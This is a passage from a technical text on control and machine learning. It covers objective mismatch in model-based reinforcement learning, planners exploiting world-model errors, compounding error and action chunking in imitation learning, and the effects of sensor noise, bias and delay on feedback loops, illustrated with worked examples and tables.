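In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model from data and then uses it to choose actions that earn a high reward. Training minimises the model's prediction error, but the user cares about the reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this discrepancy in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward it earned. More accurate models tended to earn more on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

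They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often they arise. It does show that a good accuracy score alone cannot guarantee a good reward.

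Their remedy gives more weight in training to states near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand, and models whose training focused too closely on it did worse because the cart strayed from it in use. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys a family of such methods.

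A recent experiment shows the mismatch in both directions on one machine. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, simulated a quadrotor that flies to a goal past obstacles. At each step a planner scores 512 candidate action sequences by predicting one second ahead. The researchers swapped the predictor and left the rest of the system alone:

| Predictor | Median position error after 1 s | Successes in 100 scenes | Crashes | Median time to goal |
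|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | 32.8 cm | 68 | 13 | 4.25 s |
| Equations plus learned correction | 8.2 cm | 69 | 21 | 2.75 s |
| Fully learned | 6.3 cm | 69 | 22 | 3.00 s |
| Detailed equations, true parameters | 2.6 cm | 69 | 16 | 3.20 s |

The largest prediction error was 12.6 times the smallest, but statistical tests on matched scenes detected no difference in success. This does not show that the predictors are equally good, because 63 scenes succeeded and 23 failed in all eight configurations of the system, leaving few in which a better predictor could have changed the outcome. Obstacle detection caused many of the failures. Flight times did differ, and flights that used the simple equations were the slowest.

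Min and colleagues then kept the predictors fixed but gave them wrong values for two inputs, the drone's mass and thrust. With the mass 10 percent too high and the thrust 10 percent too low, the implied acceleration from thrust is 18 percent too small. Success for the equations with a learned correction fell from 69 percent to 8 percent, although the drone itself had not changed. With errors in the opposite direction, it fell to 18 percent. Even under these faults, prediction error was a poor guide to success. In one trained copy of the model, a condition with a median error of 61 cm had 8 successes, while one with a larger median error of 75 cm had 17.

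Retraining with randomly perturbed mass and thrust inputs restored success to 65 percent. Before retraining, the faulty inputs shifted the predicted position by about 62 cm, and scrambling the record of recent flight shifted it by 2 cm. After retraining, the shifts were 9 cm and 15 cm, so the predictions now depend more on how the drone has been responding and less on the mass and thrust inputs. Retraining did no detectable harm when the inputs were exact, but when the state measurements were noisy and late, the retrained model succeeded in 66 scenes and the original in 73.

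### When two modules share a wrong input

The same repair backfired in another part of the system. The drone has no wind sensor, so a separate learned module estimates the wind from recent motion and passes it to the predictor. In strong wind with obstacles, success was 39 percent when the predictor received a wind of zero and 67 percent when it received the estimate. The wind module also uses the mass and thrust values. Min and colleagues compared three versions of the module, first when only the wind module received the wrong values and then when the predictor did too.

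| Wind estimator | Correct values | Wrong in wind module only | Wrong in both modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Trained on perturbed values | 57% | 56% | 56% |
| Equation-based observer | 66% | 44% | 63% |

When the wind module is tested alone, the version trained on perturbed values does better than the standard version, 56 to 49. In a real drone, both modules would probably read the same stored mass and thrust, and in that case the standard version does better, 67 to 56.

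This happens because two errors cancel. Suppose the rotors really produce an acceleration of 10 m/s², but the stored values imply 8.2. The wind module compares the observed 10 with the expected 8.2 and attributes the difference of 1.8 to wind. If the predictor uses the same wrong values, it adds 1.8 to 8.2 and gets the right total. If it uses correct values, it adds the nonexistent wind to 10 and gets 11.8. Training on perturbed values makes the wind module less sensitive to the stored values, which also removes most of the cancellation.

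On recorded flights, the acceleration errors followed this pattern: the standard module's error was 1.10 m/s² with correct values, 1.93 with the fault in one module and 1.00 with the fault in both. Cancellation explains only part of the result, since predictions over the full second did not become detectably more accurate when both modules shared the fault. With the mass too low and the thrust too high, the two learned modules kept the same ranking, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. These results come from one simulated drone, with faults chosen as stress tests, but they are enough to show that a component can become more robust in isolation and still make the loop worse.

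### How planners exploit model errors

Planners can exploit a model's errors just as policies trained in a simulator do. A planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan will have a predicted cost of about 7.5, or about 6.8 if there are 1,000 plans. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching more plans turns up a larger error.

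Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models, which learn to predict the future in an image encoder's compressed representation. Their planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. On a task of steering through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

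The effect appeared in 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other 6, it failed on at most 8 percent.

Bad plans are hard to recognise from the model's own output because the search selects plans whose predicted outcomes look successful. Scores computed from those predictions separated failing from working plans little better than chance. Tian and colleagues therefore check the actions. A small second network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. This raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 percent and added at most about 3 percent to planning time. In those runs, the system carried out the whole plan without new observations. The check also raised success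 on a cube-moving task from 70 to 81 percent when the system replanned along the way, so replanning does not remove the problem.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better on the real plant. In the one-variable loop, the model with b = 1 ranks a gain of 1.2 above a gain of 0.7, because the first would remove a deviation in one step and the second would only halve it. If the true b is 1.8, the ranking is reversed, because the gain of 1.2 multiplies the deviation by −0.96 per step and the gain of 0.7 multiplies it by −0.06.

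The paper proves that if the policies under comparison can vary continuously in every direction, any model that does not reproduce their true ranking exactly is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies score the same. Exploitation in this sense can do almost no harm, since it includes swapping two almost equally good policies. The paper therefore introduces a weaker notion of safety and derives a planning horizon within which a model satisfies it.

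### When accuracy does help

Accuracy is still useful, and a precise result supports this for linear quadratic control, an important class of problems. *Certainty equivalence* means fitting a model to data and then designing the policy as if the model were exact, as the designer of the one-variable loop did. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that when the error ε in the model's parameters is small enough, the cost of this approach exceeds that of the best possible policy by at most a constant times ε². Halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

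The square appears because cost is flat near its minimum. A policy slightly off the optimum costs almost nothing extra, just as someone standing a step away from the lowest point of a valley is hardly any higher. In the one-variable loop, let a random disturbance enter at each step and take the mean squared deviation as the cost. The policy with k = 1.2 then has the following extra cost compared with a policy tuned to the true b:

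| True b | Error in b | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 240% |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | infinite |

For small errors the cost grows with the square, and it reaches infinity at the stability limit from the previous section.

The theorem requires a linear plant, normally distributed disturbances, and a known cost that is quadratic in deviations and effort. It also requires the model error ε to be below a threshold. This threshold must depend on the plant, because a plant whose actuator has a tiny effect can differ from one with no working actuator by an arbitrarily small ε. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier design by Dean and colleagues that explicitly allows for model error. The earlier design's guaranteed extra cost grows in proportion to ε, which is a weaker guarantee when ε is small,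 but the design remains stable for larger errors. A designer can therefore treat the model as exact when there is plenty of data, but should not when the model is rough.

The theorem also covers LQG designs. Mania and colleagues explain that this does not contradict Doyle, because their bound applies to one given plant and cost at a time, whereas he showed that no margin holds for all plants and costs. In his example, the threshold for ε shrinks as the two gains grow. Below the threshold, performance improves quickly as the model becomes more accurate, but the threshold cannot be determined from the prediction error.

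Outside linear plants the evidence is less clear, but accuracy seems to help most when it concerns the effects of the actions the policy will take. In the quadrotor study, smaller acceleration errors went with more successes across nine combinations of wind module and fault (rank correlation −0.84). *World-in-World* (2025) tested video-generating world models by the success of agents that used them. Visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and how well the predicted video followed the actions mattered more. Further training on recorded actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. Most published scores do not measure this kind of accuracy. The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) reports that the benchmark suites built for world models score open-loop predictions. It found only four benchmarks that score a world model by its success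 in a closed loop.

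## How small errors compound when a learned policy acts on its own results

Accuracy scores for learned policies can mislead in the same way as accuracy scores for models. In *imitation learning*, a program learns a policy from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm by remote control. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, fits the policy to the recorded pairs of situation and action. The designer checks how closely the policy's actions match the expert's on recordings held back from training.

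Those recordings contain only situations the expert reached. When the policy runs by itself, a small error in one action moves the plant to a state slightly further from the training data. The next action then tends to have a larger error, which moves the plant further away again. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

### Growth against damping

Let b be 1 in the one-variable loop, so that x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), and suppose the expert uses a gain of 0.3, which removes a tenth of any deviation per step. Three imitators have gains of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each also adds 0.01 too much to every action. Their loops multiply the existing deviation by 0.9, 1 and 1.1 per step. Starting from zero, the deviations are:

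| Step | Gain 0.3 (× 0.9) | Gain 0.2 (× 1) | Gain 0.1 (× 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | just under 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With a gain of 0.3, an error of 0.01 per step never pushes the deviation above 0.1, because at that size the loop removes as much per step as the error adds. With a gain of 0.1, the same error produces a deviation over 100 times larger by step 50.

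These imitators are hard to tell apart using the expert's recordings. If the expert keeps the deviation below 0.05, the worst imitator's actions differ from the expert's by at most 0.02. The difference is 0.21 at a deviation of 1 and 2.3 at a deviation of 11.6. The harmful error is in how the policy reacts to deviations, and a good expert rarely lets them get large enough for the recordings to show the right reaction.

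### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Early analyses counted how often a policy's action differed from the expert's. Suppose this happens with probability ε at each step, in states the expert would reach, and that the loss at each step is at most 1. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to the maximum loss at that step and every later one. A first mistake at step t of T has a probability of at most ε and adds at most T − t + 1 to the loss, so the total expected loss is at most about εT²/2. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, this bound is about 50, or half the maximum possible loss. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits this type of analysis to Ross and Bagnell (2010).

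The standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the data collected so far.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data.

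The training data now include states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the final policy errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the expected extra cost is at most uεT. In the example above, with u = 3, this is 3 instead of 50. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable, since u can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the task. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

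DAgger is laborious on a real machine because someone has to run a policy that still makes mistakes, and an expert has to say what the right action would have been in the situations it led to.

### Why continuous actions are harder

The quadratic bound is only useful if the policy can match the expert's action exactly. A policy that chooses between a few buttons can do this, and so can a language model that chooses the next word, although its earlier mistakes can still cause later ones. But a motor command is a real number, which a learned policy almost never reproduces exactly. The probability of a mistake, ε, is therefore essentially 1 however small the errors are, which makes the bound useless.

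Simchowitz and colleagues asked what can happen instead under conditions that look favourable. The plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, in the strong sense that the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially. The learner has only recordings of the expert and does not know how the plant responds. The learned policy must be "simple", meaning smooth, without memory, and with either no random noise or noise that has the same distribution in every state.

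In some problems of this kind, a policy's error in use provably grows exponentially with the number of steps, H, even when its error on the expert's states is small. The error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error on the expert's states. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and 130 for 100. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result holds for any training method that uses only recordings of the expert, even one that knows the cost function.

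The proof uses two plants that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the constants, they are:

| | Next x₁ | Next x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1.4 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ + u₁ | −0.6 x₁ + 0.2 x₂ + u₂ |
| Plant B | −0.9 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ + u₁ | 0.2 x₂ + u₂ |

Both plants return to rest without control. In the recordings, x₁ starts at zero and the expert applies u₁ = −0.6 x₂, which keeps x₁ at zero while x₂ shrinks by 80 percent per step. The recordings from the two plants are identical and contain no information about how the expert would react if x₁ deviated from zero.

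The learner must still react to x₁ in some way, so suppose it applies u₁ = −0.6 x₂ + a x₁. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in plant A and by −0.9 + a in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the size of x₁ grows by 15 percent per step in either plant, and an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 10 after 50 steps.

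Plant A becomes unstable because the learner copies the expert. On its own, the plant is stable because a rise in x₁ lowers x₂, which then pulls x₁ back down. The copied action −0.6 x₂ cancels that pull. The expert in plant A cancels it too, but also reacts to x₁, and that reaction never appears in the recordings. Taking no action would be safe in both plants, but it would not imitate the expert. In the full construction, the first error in x₁ comes from a separate region of states where the expert's actions are too complicated to learn exactly.

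Knowledge of the plant would solve the problem by letting the learner consider only policies that stabilise the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction and found that, as training went on, the policy's error fell on held-out recordings but rose in use. Random actions kept the plant closer to the target than any learned policy did.

If the plant may be unstable without control, there are problems where the error in use grows at least in proportion to 2^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. This holds for every policy learned from the expert's recordings, including policies with memory and any kind of randomness. At that rate, ten steps multiply an error by about 1,000. The theorem applies only to plants with many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps, and the paper describes strategies that avoid the problem in a certain unstable plant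 with one variable. Both results concern worst cases, so they rule out a general guarantee that a small error on the recordings means a small error in use, but they do not predict how fast errors grow on a typical robot.

### Executing actions in chunks

One remedy is for the policy to choose several actions at once and carry them out without using new observations in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that these action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without control and the chunks are long enough.

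Suppose the learner is controlling plant A but wrongly infers that it is plant B, and so copies the expert for B, who reacts to x₁ with a = 0.9. If the policy observes the state at every step, x₁ grows by a factor of 2.3 each time. If it instead plans a whole chunk using its model of plant B, the first action still multiplies x₁ by 2.3, but the model predicts that this action has removed the deviation, so the rest of the plan doesn't react to it. The deviation rises to about 3.1 times its original size and then shrinks, because plant A is stable when left alone. It is 1.04 times its original size after 14 steps, 0.89 times after 15, and 0.16 times after 25. Chunks of 15 steps or more therefore make the loop stable, even though the model is completely wrong about x₁.

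In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with how steeply the policy reacts and how far deviations can rise before they decay. The learner's implicit model of the plant may be arbitrarily wrong, but the policy must be stable on that model, an assumption the paper lists among its limitations. The policy must also execute the chunk, since predicting a chunk and carrying out only its first action gives no protection.

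Many robot arms meet the condition on the plant because they have a second feedback loop. The learned policy outputs target positions, and a conventional controller reads the joint sensors many times a second to move the arm to them. The policy's plant is therefore the arm and this controller together, which tend to be stable. When a simulated arm of this kind had to hang up a tool, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

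### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, before the plant carries them out. The noise pushes the plant off its usual path, so the recordings also show how the expert brings it back. In the one-variable loop, when noise pushes x to 0.5, the expert responds with −0.15, while the worst imitator would respond with −0.04. In the undisturbed recordings, their actions never differed by more than 0.02.

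When noise is added to the expert's actions during data collection, the recording must contain the action the expert intended, without the noise. On HalfCheetah, with noise of about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1, policies trained on the noisy actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved. Some runs should also be recorded with no added noise. In a nonlinear plant, noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path, so a policy trained only on them can keep an error that better fitting will not remove.

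With such a mixture, the policy's error in use is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to the length of the task. The guarantee holds only if the expert stabilises the plant and the plant, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth. Contact between a gripper and an object is often not smooth. In the simulations, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, even though its expert supplied all the data before training began. The experts were trained networks, and Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots.

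The result is consistent with the exponential lower bound for unstable plants, because that bound applies to recordings of the expert's undisturbed behaviour. Simchowitz and colleagues themselves prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the recordings are spread out enough around the expert's usual path.

### Measuring the stability assumption

The guarantee for chunking assumes that a stable plant shrinks deviations at some minimum rate in every state. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption in simulation on twelve manipulation tasks, such as lifting a block, opening a drawer and hanging up a tool.

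Goyal adds a small error, about as large as the trained policy's typical prediction error, to one action from a given state and compares the result with an undisturbed run. In the open-loop test, the remaining actions stay exactly as recorded. In the closed-loop test, the policy gets a new observation at every step and can correct the deviation. For each test, Goyal fits an exponential growth rate to the difference between the two runs. A state counts as stable if the deviation at least halves over the measurement window at the fitted rate, and as unstable if it at least doubles, provided that the sign of the rate is statistically clear. All other states count as unresolved.

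For states from the demonstrations, the open-loop results depended heavily on the window:

| Window | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% | 3–31% |
| 8 steps | 0–6.2% | 40–85% |

The ranges cover the twelve tasks. Most states were unresolved over 24 steps, mainly because the fitted rates were small. Results for the two windows differ so much because deviations typically grew in the first few steps and then levelled off.

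This pattern is less alarming than it looks from the 8-step figures. The theory allows deviations to grow for a while before they decay, as they do in plant A, and some of the early growth may occur only because the arm takes time to carry out the wrong command. The lack of decay over 24 steps is a bigger problem for the guarantee. This could happen if the arm receives its commands as movements relative to its current position, because after one wrong movement, the remaining recorded commands would leave it displaced by the same amount. Errors would then add up from step to step, as in the middle column of the first table, but would not grow exponentially.

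Observing again at every step did not reliably help either. In each of the ten tasks with a trained policy, the closed-loop test found only 3 to 88 stable states, against hundreds that were not stable. Observing again often changed the result from clear error growth to unresolved, but almost never to clear shrinkage. Goyal attributes this to training data that contain few recoveries, a gap that noise injection is meant to fill.

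The study is a preprint by one researcher. It followed one error at a time, so it did not measure how errors from successive chunks add up. It also did not test which chunk length leads to the most successes. But it gives good reason to doubt that either the plant or the policy reliably removes small errors on these tasks.

### Other reasons why chunking works

If plants often fail to shrink errors, the success of chunking on robots needs a further explanation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that chunking helps mainly because human demonstrators rely on memory. A person may pause, or decide early on to grasp a cup from the left, without the current camera image showing it. A policy that sees only the latest one or two images can't tell how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk can contain the whole pause.

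Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many of 15 predicted actions the robot carried out before its next observation. When the demonstrator was a program that used only the current state, success fell almost steadily as that number rose, and observing after every action worked best. On a furniture assembly task, using a variant of DAgger to reduce compounding error changed the best number of actions much less than changing the demonstrator did. In further experiments, policies given a long enough history no longer benefited from carrying out several actions between observations, and those that observed most often performed best.

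This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, where chunks helped even though the demonstrator used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small training set in that experiment increased compounding error. They also point out that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, and that keeping only its successful runs may have made its behaviour seem to depend on the past. Both explanations are still hypotheses. If the first is right, compounding error matters most when demonstrations are scarce.

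In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) find that chunking reduces compounding error, but that a simpler change can do the same. On 90 simulated tasks, they tested policies that chose a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. These policies succeeded at least as often as chunked ones. Such a policy can't react immediately to the results of its latest errors. This delay differs from the ignored delay that destabilised the one-variable loop, because the policy learned to predict the right action from an old observation. In other settings, delay did not fully account for chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, since a chunked policy works like a group of policies with different delays.

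### What chunking gives up

Chunking removes feedback, which helps when the policy reacts wrongly to deviations but hurts when something unexpected happens. In the one-variable loop, a disturbance would keep growing until the chunk ends, as it did under the fixed plan. Even with a stable plant, the policy can fail if the disturbance changes the task. If someone moves a cup, the arm can follow its planned path exactly and still miss the cup.

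Robots that follow a whole plan without looking show the cost most clearly. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a robot arm that plans once and then executes the plan without new observations. This is enough when the scene is static and the arm follows its path accurately, but it fails when objects move or grasps slip. *ActOR* (2026) compares plans with and without feedback for a humanoid robot doing chores in operating rooms:

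| Condition | Successes with feedback | Successes with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 50 of 60 | 28 of 60 |
| Robot stops 1–2 m from its target | 15 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Object moved by at least 0.5 m | 11 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| First grasp off by 5–8 cm | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The fixed plan could neither retry a failed step nor replan, so the table shows the combined benefit of retrying and replanning. The table also overstates how much ordinary chunks reduce performance, because they end much sooner than the fixed plan. Zeng and colleagues say the longest chunks in leading systems last 0.5 to 1 second, so a robot using them can react to a slipped grasp within about a second.

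Shorter chunks let the robot react sooner, but this helps only if the policy reacts correctly. Goyal found almost no states where a deviation grew during a chunk but shrank when the policy used a new observation at every step. For policies like these, designers would need to add examples of recovery to the training data before they could expect shorter chunks to reduce the error.

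## Sensor fidelity: noise, bias, delay and missing readings

Measuring more often helps only if the readings are good. *Sensor fidelity* is how closely, promptly and reliably readings follow the true state. Readings can scatter randomly around the truth (noise), be off by a constant amount (bias), arrive late (delay) or not arrive at all. These faults affect a feedback loop very differently. In the one-variable loop below, b is 1 unless stated otherwise, so the model is exactly right and any error comes from the sensor.

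### Noise

Suppose each reading is the true deviation plus a random error with variance N, and a random disturbance with variance W also pushes the plant at each step. The policy multiplies the reading by −k, so it also injects k times the sensor's error into the plant. The variance of the deviation settles at

(k²N + W) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

| Gain k | Share of noise variance passed on | Share of disturbance variance left | Total if N = W = 1 |
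|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 2.13 |
| 0.37 | 0.44 | 3.21 | 3.65 |

The gain of 1.2, which is ideal with a perfect sensor, amplifies the noise. Halving it to 0.6 cuts the noise passed on by more than half, but each disturbance then takes longer to die out. The lower gain is better once the noise variance exceeds about 0.64 times the disturbance variance. Every gain passes on at least 0.44 of the noise, because the plant is unstable and the policy has to keep reacting to the sensor readings.

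### The Kalman filter

Instead of tuning the gain by hand, a designer can put a Kalman filter, the state estimator mentioned with Doyle's counterexample, between the sensor and the policy. It keeps an estimate of the state and the variance P of that estimate's error. In the one-variable loop it repeats two steps:

1. Predict. The new estimate is 1.2 times the old one plus the action. The variance becomes 1.44 P + W, since the plant magnifies the old error and a new disturbance comes in.
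2. Correct. When a reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate a fraction K of the way from the prediction to the reading, where K = P/(P + N) and P is now the predicted variance. The variance then shrinks to (1 − K)P.

K is large when the prediction is uncertain or the sensor is precise. With N = W = 1, the predicted variance settles at 1.95 and K at 0.66. If the policy multiplies the estimate by −1.2, the predicted next deviation is always zero, so the estimate is 0.66 times the reading. This is equivalent to using a gain of 0.79 on the reading itself, which is the best row in the table.

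With the filter, this small loop tolerates some model error, staying stable for any true b between 0.25 and 2.77. With two variables, as in Doyle's plant, the same design method can leave a margin of only a few percent. The filter also requires correct values of N and W, which can change with the weather, as in Al Makdah and colleagues' camera example.

### Bias

If every reading is too high by d, the loop settles at −kd/(k − 0.2), which is −1.2d with a gain of 1.2 and −1.5d with a gain of 0.6. A higher gain brings the resting point closer to −d but never past it. Adding integral action, which keeps increasing the correction until the average reading is zero, settles the plant at exactly −d. As with the misreading speedometer, the plant is off target even though the reading is correct for the target.

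It is tempting to think that a good model could find the offset by comparing predicted with actual readings. But with a constant bias, the readings obey

y(t+1) = 1.2 y(t) + u(t) − 0.2d,

which is also how the readings of a perfect sensor would behave if something were steadily pushing the plant by −0.2d. A bias of 1 and a push of −0.2 produce identical readings under any policy, except at the moment when the bias first appears. The two call for different actions, and no amount of filtering can tell them apart. The designer needs either a second source of information or a good reason to rule out steady pushes.

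### What noise-trained robot policies learn

Robot policies trained by imitation often get object positions from a camera system, and designers add noise to those positions during training so the policy doesn't learn to rely on them too much. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how much these policies discount the positions and whether doing so protects them when they run on their own.

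The experiments used two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and moving a can, with 200 human demonstrations each. Malili trained two kinds of policy, a diffusion policy (which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones) and a plain neural network, with random errors added to the object's position. He then shifted the reported position by 5 mm in states from the demonstrations and recorded how much the actions changed, relative to a policy trained on clean readings. He calls this ratio α. It followed the formula

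α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the training noise. This is the Kalman filter's K, with V in place of the prediction's variance. The second source of information is the robot's own position. A human demonstrator steers toward the object, so the position of the arm reveals roughly where the object is, and V is the variance of the error in that implied guess. For the diffusion policies the guess behaved as if it were accurate to about 7 mm, so with 12 mm of training noise they followed only about a quarter of a shift in the reading.

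V has to be measured on a trained policy. Malili measured it once for each learner and task, at 12 mm of noise, and predicted α at ten other combinations before training those policies. The predictions were off by 0.025 on average. A standard statistical formula that estimates V from the demonstrations alone was off by 0.37 on average, because it gave a value of around 30 mm for the accuracy of the guess.

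When a policy follows only a quarter of a shift in the camera reading, how well this protects it against a biased camera depends on whether a person or the policy is moving the arm. In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object moved the arm, so the arm's position was independent evidence of where the object was. When the policy runs by itself, it moves the arm toward where it estimates the object to be, so the arm's position only reflects that estimate. Until the gripper touches something, a constant offset in the reading also looks the same as a real change in the object's position, just as a bias in the one-variable loop looks the same as a push.

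Malili tested this with a constant offset of 10 mm. Fifteen noise-trained policies were competent enough, and had a low enough α, for the test to be informative. All fifteen followed the offset more than expected from their α, and eight followed it at least 80 percent of the way. He had predicted that all of them would follow it fully, so he counts the result as mixed. The plain networks that followed the offset only partly also followed a real displacement of the object only partly, so they were sluggish rather than robust. He did not run that check on the diffusion policies, so some of those may have kept a little protection against the offset.

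The discount also had a price. These are the diffusion policies on the can task, tested with perfect readings:

| Training noise | α | Success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

Malili predicted the success rates at 9 and 18 mm from α before running the policies, and was within 3 percentage points both times. A curve fitted to the training noise predicts them equally well, so the low α may not be the cause. Even with 12 mm of noise at test time, none of the diffusion policies trained with noise beat the one trained without it on average. Training with noise did improve plain networks on the nut task, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

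One researcher did this work in simulation, with two training runs per setting and artificial noise that is independent from one moment to the next. Real camera errors depend on viewpoint and on what is blocking the view, and policies that work directly from images may behave differently. The argument about who moves the arm doesn't depend on those details, so it is still a good reason to distrust any robustness score computed on recorded states.

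### Delay

Suppose the sensor is accurate but each reading is d steps old. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − k x(t − d), and the range of gains k that keeps it stable shrinks quickly as d grows. The last column shows what happens if the policy uses its model to work out the present state from the old reading.

| Delay in steps | Stable gains, acting on the old reading | True b tolerated when predicting ahead, k = 1.2 |
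|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.17 to 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.31 to 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 | 0.42 to 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 | 0.52 to 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 | 0.60 to 1.40 |
| 5 | none | 0.67 to 1.33 |
| 10 | none | 0.87 to 1.13 |

The lower limit stays at 0.2, but the upper limit falls as the delay grows, because a strong push based on an old reading arrives after the deviation has changed. At a delay of five steps, the two limits meet. In general, a plant that grows by a factor a per step can be stabilised this way only if a is below (d + 1)/d, where d is the delay in steps. For d = 5, this bound is exactly 1.2. Kuruklis proved the rule in 1994, and Değer and Bolat (2017) quote it.

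Delay therefore also reduces how much model error the loop can tolerate. With one step of delay, a gain of 0.45 keeps the loop stable for any true b between 0.44 and 2.2. With four steps, the best gain is about 0.23, and the loop is stable only if b is between 0.87 and 1.16.

Plants whose state doesn't grow by itself can tolerate much longer delays. If the growth factor is 1 instead of 1.2, the upper limit on the gain for a delay of d steps is 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). Matsunaga restates this formula in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*. The limit is 1 for one step of delay, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five. It never reaches zero, so a policy with a low enough gain can remain stable under any delay.

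For an unstable plant the usual remedy is to predict ahead. The policy remembers its recent actions, runs the model forward from the old reading, and reacts to the predicted present. If the model is exact, every gain between 0.2 and 2.2 works again, whatever the delay. If b is wrong, each remembered action adds an error to the prediction, and the plant's growth magnifies the older ones. With k = 1.2 the deviation shrinks only if

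|1 − b| < 1/1.2^(d+1).

Each further step of delay cuts the permitted error in b by a sixth. If the true b is 0.9, predicting ahead easily stabilizes the loop that diverged when one step of delay was ignored, but with a delay of 12 steps the same 10 percent error makes it unstable.

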